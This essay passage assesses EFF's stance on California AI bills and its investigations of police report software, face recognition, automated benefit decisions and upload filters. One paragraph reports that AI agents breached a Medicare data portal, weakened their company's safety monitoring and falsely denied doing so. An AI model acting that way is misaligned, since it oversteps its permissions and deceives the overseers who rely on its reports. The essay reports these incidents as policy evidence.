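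SB 53 could still cause trouble for small developers because it has no dollar floor on training costs, so more of them will cross the threshold of 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. The state's technology department must advise on new definitions by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. CalCompute, the part of SB 1047 that EFF liked best, could also run into trouble because the law makes it depend on future funding. It has become a planning exercise with a report due on January 1, 2027.

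Narrowing the law had drawbacks for other people too. Legislators dropped independent audits and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure reporting channel but thought the protections fell short.

### Licences for AI models

Some proposals go further and would require companies to get a government licence before training or releasing a powerful model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested such a system to the US Senate in May 2023. The Assembly committee insisted that SB 1047 did not create one. But the bill's June text came close, because from 2028 developers would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. Later amendments replaced the certificate with yearly audits.

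Both main complaints in EFF's 2024 letter apply to licensing, though the letter does not discuss it. A licence gives officials discretion over what people may release, and rich companies can most easily bear the cost of applying. EFF returned to the complaint about discretion in June 2026, under Ozer, when it compared the export controls on Anthropic's models with the old encryption licences. Published criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal to a court would do much to address that complaint, but less to address the cost.

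### Present harms and catastrophic risk

In the 2024 letter, EFF also objected to the purpose of SB 1047, writing that a focus on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". EFF made the same argument after Cohn left, when Newsom issued an executive order on September 18, 2026, to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of an AI "kill switch". In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026), including Tsukayama, welcomed the order as the start of a needed discussion. But they said the most immediate concerns were "not about sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence", and pointed to biased automated decisions in areas such as employment.

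EFF is right that people are already losing jobs or benefits because of bad software, and that a law against future disasters does nothing for them. Its claim about attention is harder to support, because California legislators were working on both problems in the same 2024 session. They considered AB 2930, which would have required companies to assess automated decision tools for discrimination. Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024) reports that EFF and the American Staffing Association opposed the bill before legislators narrowed it to employment decisions. EFF's opposition is not necessarily inconsistent with its concern about present harms, since a civil-liberties group may oppose such a bill because it is too weak.

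A stronger reply from people who fear catastrophe is that courts can partly repair the harm from a biased hiring tool, but a large enough disaster leaves no chance to try again, so waiting for proof may mean waiting too long. The International AI Safety Report, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in its analysis of SB 53, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early on thin evidence can also produce useless rules.

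Events in 2026 added to what had been thin evidence. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so.

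None of these agents was a rogue superintelligence, and EFF could fairly call the Medicare breach a security failure that ordinary privacy law should cover. But AI systems acting outside their instructions are already causing harm and may cause more, so "sci-fi" no longer describes the worry well. The incidents leave open how likely such failures are to grow into a catastrophe.

The Medicare breach also exposes a gap in SB 53, because a similar breach in California would probably not have to be reported. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this clearly raises catastrophic risk. Wider incident reporting would help both sides of this dispute and would cost small developers far less than audits or licences.

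### EFF's alternatives: privacy law and fair use

EFF's main alternative to AI-specific rules is a strong general privacy law. *Privacy First*, a white paper EFF published in 2023 under Cohn, called for companies to collect only the data they need, get people's consent first and stop tracking them to target ads. It also called for people to be able to sue companies that broke these rules. Such a law would limit the personal data available for training AI and for profiling people, but it would do little about a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

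Privacy law, EFF's preferred remedy, can also entrench incumbents. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used fewer outside technology vendors just after Europe's data-protection law took effect in 2018, and that Google's relative share grew. The costs of privacy law need the same scrutiny that EFF gave the costs of SB 1047.

EFF argues that training AI on protected works is generally fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Cohn considers copyright the wrong tool for dealing with AI. California's AB 412 would make developers tell copyright owners, on request, whether their works were in the training data. In 2025, under Cohn, EFF warned that the bill could crush startups and strengthen the largest technology companies. After Ozer took over, EFF restated its opposition in its *A.B. 412 Opposition Letter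 June 2026* (2026).

Two federal judges in San Francisco partly supported EFF's view in June 2025. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but suggested that authors could often win by showing that AI output floods the market for their work. Few startups could pay a $1.5 billion settlement, which helps EFF's entrenchment argument. Fair use also has a cost for authors, who receive nothing when a company trains on lawfully bought copies of their books.

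The European Union's AI Act should eventually provide a better test than SB 53 of whether regulation entrenches large companies, because it reaches more developers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and regulators can also consider other factors, such as the number of business users. Open-source models below that level are exempt from some documentation duties. If the Act pushes small developers out or stops companies from releasing weights in Europe, EFF's 2024 forecast will look much stronger.

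### Defending states' power to regulate

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, would take the choice away from states. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court and prepare legislation to override them. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said it was too early to decide whether to sue, according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. EFF opposed preemption while Cohn was still in charge.

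Criticising a state's bill is consistent with defending the state's right to pass one. EFF has backed some state AI laws, including California's rules on AI-written police reports. SB 1047 also shows why state power is useful, because California debated a flawed bill, rejected it and passed a more careful one within a year. Preemption without a federal replacement would have left no law in place of California's.

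EFF's entrenchment argument also helps its opponents, because fifty different laws cost more to follow than one, and that cost is a greater burden for a startup than for Google. EFF can answer that states should exempt small developers, as SB 53 largely does, and that a federal law could set a minimum standard while letting states go further. SB 53 already allows something similar, since the state's emergency office may accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict. But California's legislators accepted the case for uniform rules within their own state when they barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

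## Investigations of AI systems that watch, score or filter people

Cohn argues that AI fails differently from people, and that nobody can tell whether a system has failed without knowing the truth of the case. She applies this to decisions about bail and about taking children from their parents, and to predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it.

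In all of these, acting on the software's output tends to hide the evidence of a mistake. If a judge jails a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. If social workers remove a child, nobody sees what would have happened at home. Police who patrol where the software predicts crime make more arrests there, and those arrests then seem to confirm the forecast. A flawed score can also harm more people than a bad judge can, because every court that buys the software gets the same flaw.

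The truth is also missing for human decisions, but researchers can sometimes estimate it. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues did this with New York City bail records in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Some judges release far more people than others, so the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges shows roughly how similar defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released. In the team's simulation, an algorithm could have jailed about 42% fewer people with no rise in missed court dates. Cohn's argument is therefore too strong for error rates across thousands of cases, but it holds for the individual defendant, who still cannot show that a particular score was wrong.

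### Draft One and the missing first draft

Police reports are easier to check, because a camera often recorded what happened. Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells Draft One, which turns the recordings into reports. The software transcribes the audio and does not use the video. The officer enters basic facts, such as the type of incident and the seriousness of any charge, and a version of ChatGPT writes a narrative with bracketed gaps for missing details. The officer is then supposed to correct the draft, sign a statement that it matches their memory, and move the text into the department's records system.

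EFF investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025, while Cohn was executive director. That spring, EFF sent records requests to dozens of agencies that it believed were using the tool. It obtained police reports, emails, purchasing documents, department policies and software settings, and read them alongside Axon's manuals and marketing.

EFF's most important finding, published that July, was that Draft One did not keep the AI's first draft. Once an officer pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window, the draft was gone, and no log showed which sentences the software had written. An Axon product manager said at a recorded roundtable that this was by design, because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. As a result, an officer whose testimony contradicted the report could blame the AI, and supervisors had no way to see whether officers were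 correcting the drafts or approving them unread.

Some departments could not find their AI-written reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a searchable disclosure in each one. In Frederick, Colorado, an administrator who had received a records request wrote to Axon, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them." An Axon representative first said there was no filter for such reports, then exported a list from the company's internal tracking.

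EFF concluded that Axon had designed the tool to avoid accountability. The product manager's explanation supports that conclusion about the missing drafts, but the poor search tools look more like neglect, since the representative who helped Frederick wrote that Axon had not expected anyone to need such a list.

Records requests are a good way to find out what software stores and what officials write to each other about it, but they don't reliably measure how often the software goes wrong. Axon told Frederick about a bug that had let officers bypass, at least three times, a safeguard against submitting unread drafts, but that number means little without knowing how many reports officers wrote. Emails and settings would also reveal little about cases in which the tool produced a better report than a tired officer would have written.

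### Axon's reply and California's law

An Axon director defended the missing drafts by saying that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version. EFF answered that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, has two authors. In response to a separate inquiry, Axon called transparency and accountability essential to AI for public safety. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) also justifies keeping drafts only in the browser as a way to prevent copies from building up outside a department's own records system.

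The guide also describes safeguards. Departments can make the software insert absurd errors, such as a spy ring of highly trained squirrels, which officers must delete before submitting the report. Departments can also require officers to change 10% to 40% of the words. By default the tool is off for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest. But departments can change these settings, and officers can copy up to half of a draft in small pieces before they have to sign anything. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) discussed a Mother Jones investigation that found many departments trying the tool did not disclose that they used AI.

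California responded with SB 524, which the governor signed on October 10, 2025, according to KVPR (2025). The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, and the Assembly passed it 50 to 17, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, a report written partly or wholly with AI must include a notice that AI was used and the name of the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that the facts are correct. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and what footage went into it. Vendors may not sell or share the data, though they may use it to improve their systems.

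EFF supported the bill and had warned that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply. Axon then announced a setting, planned for December 2025, that saves the original draft. It is off by default, so departments elsewhere have to turn it on. Axon's 2026 guide also describes a usage report covering every officer, which addresses one of EFF's complaints. The investigation of this one design choice helped change a law and then a product within months.

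However, the law will not always make it possible to distinguish the officer's words from the software's. Draft One now lets officers dictate or type extra details before it writes a report, and generate a report without a recording. Axon does not store these added details, and SB 524 does not clearly require anyone to keep them. A saved "AI draft" may therefore repeat an officer's claim with no record of where it came from. California also exempts police narratives from public-records requests, which was already an obstacle for researchers.

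EFF reports that Utah requires a disclaimer and an accuracy check for police reports written with AI, while prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse AI-assisted narratives. EFF itself says police should not use AI to write reports.

### Trials of Draft One's speed and quality

Axon's main selling point for Draft One is speed, which a randomised trial can test far better than a records request. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) ran such a trial with the police department of Manchester, New Hampshire, and reported it in *No Man's Hand*. They assigned 42 officers to Draft One and 43 to their usual methods, then timed 755 reports from opening to submission.

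Adams and colleagues found no significant time saving. Their main estimate was that the tool saved 30 minutes per report, but the margin of error ran from about 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost, partly because a few reports took extremely long. An analysis less sensitive to those extremes put the effect between roughly 20% faster and 20% slower. A modest benefit is possible, but the result is far from the 82% saving that an officer claimed in Axon's publicity. They suggest that many officers already used templates, and that much of the work is entering data about people and evidence, which the AI does not do.

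Police departments' own figures vary more. KQED reports that officers in Campbell, California, thought the tool had saved them about 50 hours in a month, and that reports in Fort Collins, Colorado, took 8 minutes with it and 23 without. The Fort Collins comparison could be misleading if officers chose the tool for simple incidents. According to EFF, police in Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using it after three months because checking the drafts took up the time saved. One randomised trial in one city is better evidence than any of these reports, but its result may not apply to every department.

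Adams and other researchers later tested report quality by giving 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 experienced police supervisors without saying which ones involved AI. The supervisors could not tell, and they approved about 22% of each kind. They rated the two kinds no differently in overall quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, a drop from about the 50th to the 36th percentile, according to the ACLU. The accuracy result is only suggestive, because it was one of several measures and narrowly passed the usual test of significance.

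The supervisors' scores also measure how accurate a report seemed to them. Comparing drafts with body-camera recordings would come closer to the truth Cohn asks for. Departments that save the first draft now have the material to do this.

### Mapping towers on the border

EFF's work on the US–Mexico border starts with finding out where the surveillance equipment is. Cohn told Hendrix that EFF began mapping it because there is so much of it and because the border is a test bed for technology that later spreads. In March 2023 EFF released a map and dataset of more than 290 Customs and Border Protection towers, plus about 50 proposed sites. Its researchers combined government documents with satellite and street-level images and drove along the border to check locations. Some of the newer towers use AI to pick out people and vehicles and alert agents.

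Anyone can check such a map, and people who live near a tower can use it to question officials. But a tower's location reveals little about what its cameras record, how often the AI misidentifies an animal as a person, or whether the equipment works. According to an internal Border Patrol memo that NBC News obtained in October 2024, about 150 of the 500 cameras in the agency's main tower system were out of order.

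The agency argues that the towers let a few agents watch a large stretch of desert, respond more safely and find people who need rescue. Testing that claim would require data on what agents did after each alert and what happened in similar places without towers, which EFF's map does not provide.

### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Face recognition has had more testing. In a typical police search, the software compares a photo of an unknown suspect with a database and returns a ranked list of possible matches. EFF's Jennifer Lynch used government documents to criticise the FBI's system in a 2018 white paper, *Face Off*. The FBI had found that when the right person was in the database, a list of 50 candidates included them about 85% of the time, so roughly one such search in seven would list only the wrong people. The FBI has since adopted software that it says is more than 99% accurate.

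The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. Many wrongly matched photos of two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or Black than when they were white, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference. Laboratory tests can measure error rates because the testers know who is in each photo. But police often search with blurry stills from security cameras, and an officer then decides what to do with the result. The rate of wrongful arrests can therefore be much higher or lower than the software's error rate.

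Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, spent about 30 hours in custody in 2020 after a face-recognition search wrongly linked him to a watch theft. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a face-recognition result alone. By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. The count is a minimum because police do not always tell defendants that they used the software.

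Police argue that a facial recognition match is only a lead and that it helps solve serious crimes. The New York police commissioner, James O'Neill, wrote in 2019 that detectives had made 7,024 requests in 2018, which produced 1,851 possible matches and 998 arrests. Those numbers show that detectives found the tool useful, but not how many arrests were correct or how many cases detectives would have solved anyway.

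EFF wants a ban on government use of face recognition. It has also supported defendants who want to examine the technology, including in State v. Arteaga, where a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the defence could see details of the algorithm and the search. Such disclosure would also give researchers some of the missing data. The evidence so far strongly supports disclosure and rules against arrests based on a match alone. The case for a total ban depends more on EFF's concern that face recognition would let the government track everyone, a risk that grows as the software becomes more accurate.

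### Automated decisions and EFF's testimony

Michigan's MiDAS system is a rare example of a government algorithm with a known error rate. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used it to accuse people of benefit fraud, often with no human involved. MiDAS sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over three months, so someone who lost a job halfway through appeared to have earned wages while claiming benefits. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. When officials later reviewed 22,427 fully automated findings, they reversed 93% of them, and in 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. Officials could do this review because wage and claim records let them work out what had happened, but bail courts have no comparable records.

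On June 4, 2026, three days after Ozer took over from Cohn, EFF asked Congress for safeguards on government AI. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) told a House cybersecurity subcommittee that following one person used to take a lot of work, which protected everyone else, and that AI removes this protection. It could, for example, use someone's web visits, social media activity and phone location to infer that they belong to a particular mosque. He also warned that officials approve AI conclusions without checking them, and that secrecy hides the mistakes. In his spoken remarks, Guariglia (2026) cited an AI error that had sent Department of Homeland Security recruits into the field without proper training.

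His starting point was that the government should not use generative AI for mass surveillance, a use that Anthropic had refused to allow. He asked Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House had passed it 219 to 199 in 2024. He also asked for reform of Section 702, the surveillance law that the National Security Agency uses to obtain messages, including Americans', from private companies. He wanted a law to limit official secrecy and a commitment by agencies to disclose software flaws instead of saving them for spying. EFF reports that when a member asked about controls, he answered that the question was how to "rein in the agencies" that would use AI on the public.

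The main strength of limits on buying data is that they would make AI surveillance harder whether or not the AI is accurate. They would have done little for people in Michigan, where the agency used ordinary wage records. Those people needed a human to check the finding and a fair chance to contest it before the state took their money.

Guariglia also argued that companies should be free to release models without asking permission. He called limits on releases "neither appropriate nor necessary", arguing that the government could deal with new security risks by fixing its own insecure systems. Better security would help, but private companies run much of the country's critical infrastructure, and many will be slow to install updates. EFF took a softer position later that month in its essay on the export controls.

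### Upload filters

Automated filters make decisions about people's speech on a far larger scale. YouTube's Content ID compares each upload with a library of audio and video from copyright owners, who can block a matching video or take its advertising revenue. The software can recognise a song but cannot judge whether the clip is fair use. In 2020 EFF described how Content ID had flagged a New York University law school video in which experts played short extracts to explain how courts compare songs.

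According to YouTube, copyright owners made about 722 million claims through Content ID in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them and won 60% of those disputes, so at least 2.2 million claims failed. That was only about 0.3% of all claims, but the true share of bad claims is probably higher because many people never dispute one. EFF argued in its white paper *Unfiltered* (2020) that video makers don't dispute claims because they find the process confusing and fear losing their channels.

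Copyright owners reply that they could never search so many uploads by hand, and that most of them leave the videos up and collect the revenue. That is a good reason to use software to find matches, but a weaker reason to let a match decide what happens to a video before anyone has considered fair use.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to search people's devices for known images of child sexual abuse, a method called client-side scanning. Before a photo went to Apple's iCloud storage, the phone would use a neural network to turn it into a short code that stayed the same if someone resized or slightly altered the picture. The phone would then compare the code with a list drawn from child-safety organisations. Apple could not read the results until an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then check the images and report real ones to the National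 Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

The child-safety argument was serious. In 2020 Facebook sent the center more than 20 million reports, while Apple sent 265. Victims suffer again when people share images of their abuse, and matching known images is much less intrusive than having staff look through everyone's photos.

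EFF, which Cohn then led, objected that Apple would be building a back door however carefully it limited the first use. A government could order the company to add political images or religious symbols to the list, and users could not check what was on it. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had created different images that had the same code, although Apple said that further checks would catch such false matches.

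EFF warned that governments could demand that Apple use its scanner to search for forbidden political pictures. Apple never launched the system, so this remained a prediction. The warning did not depend on the error rate, since a government could misuse even a perfectly accurate scanner. Apple had promised to refuse such demands, but its promise would offer little protection if a law required it to comply.

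After protests from EFF and many security researchers, Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 it said that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to mass surveillance, which was close to EFF's original objection. Apple also began offering optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, so it cannot look for abuse images in the stored photos of anyone who turns it on.
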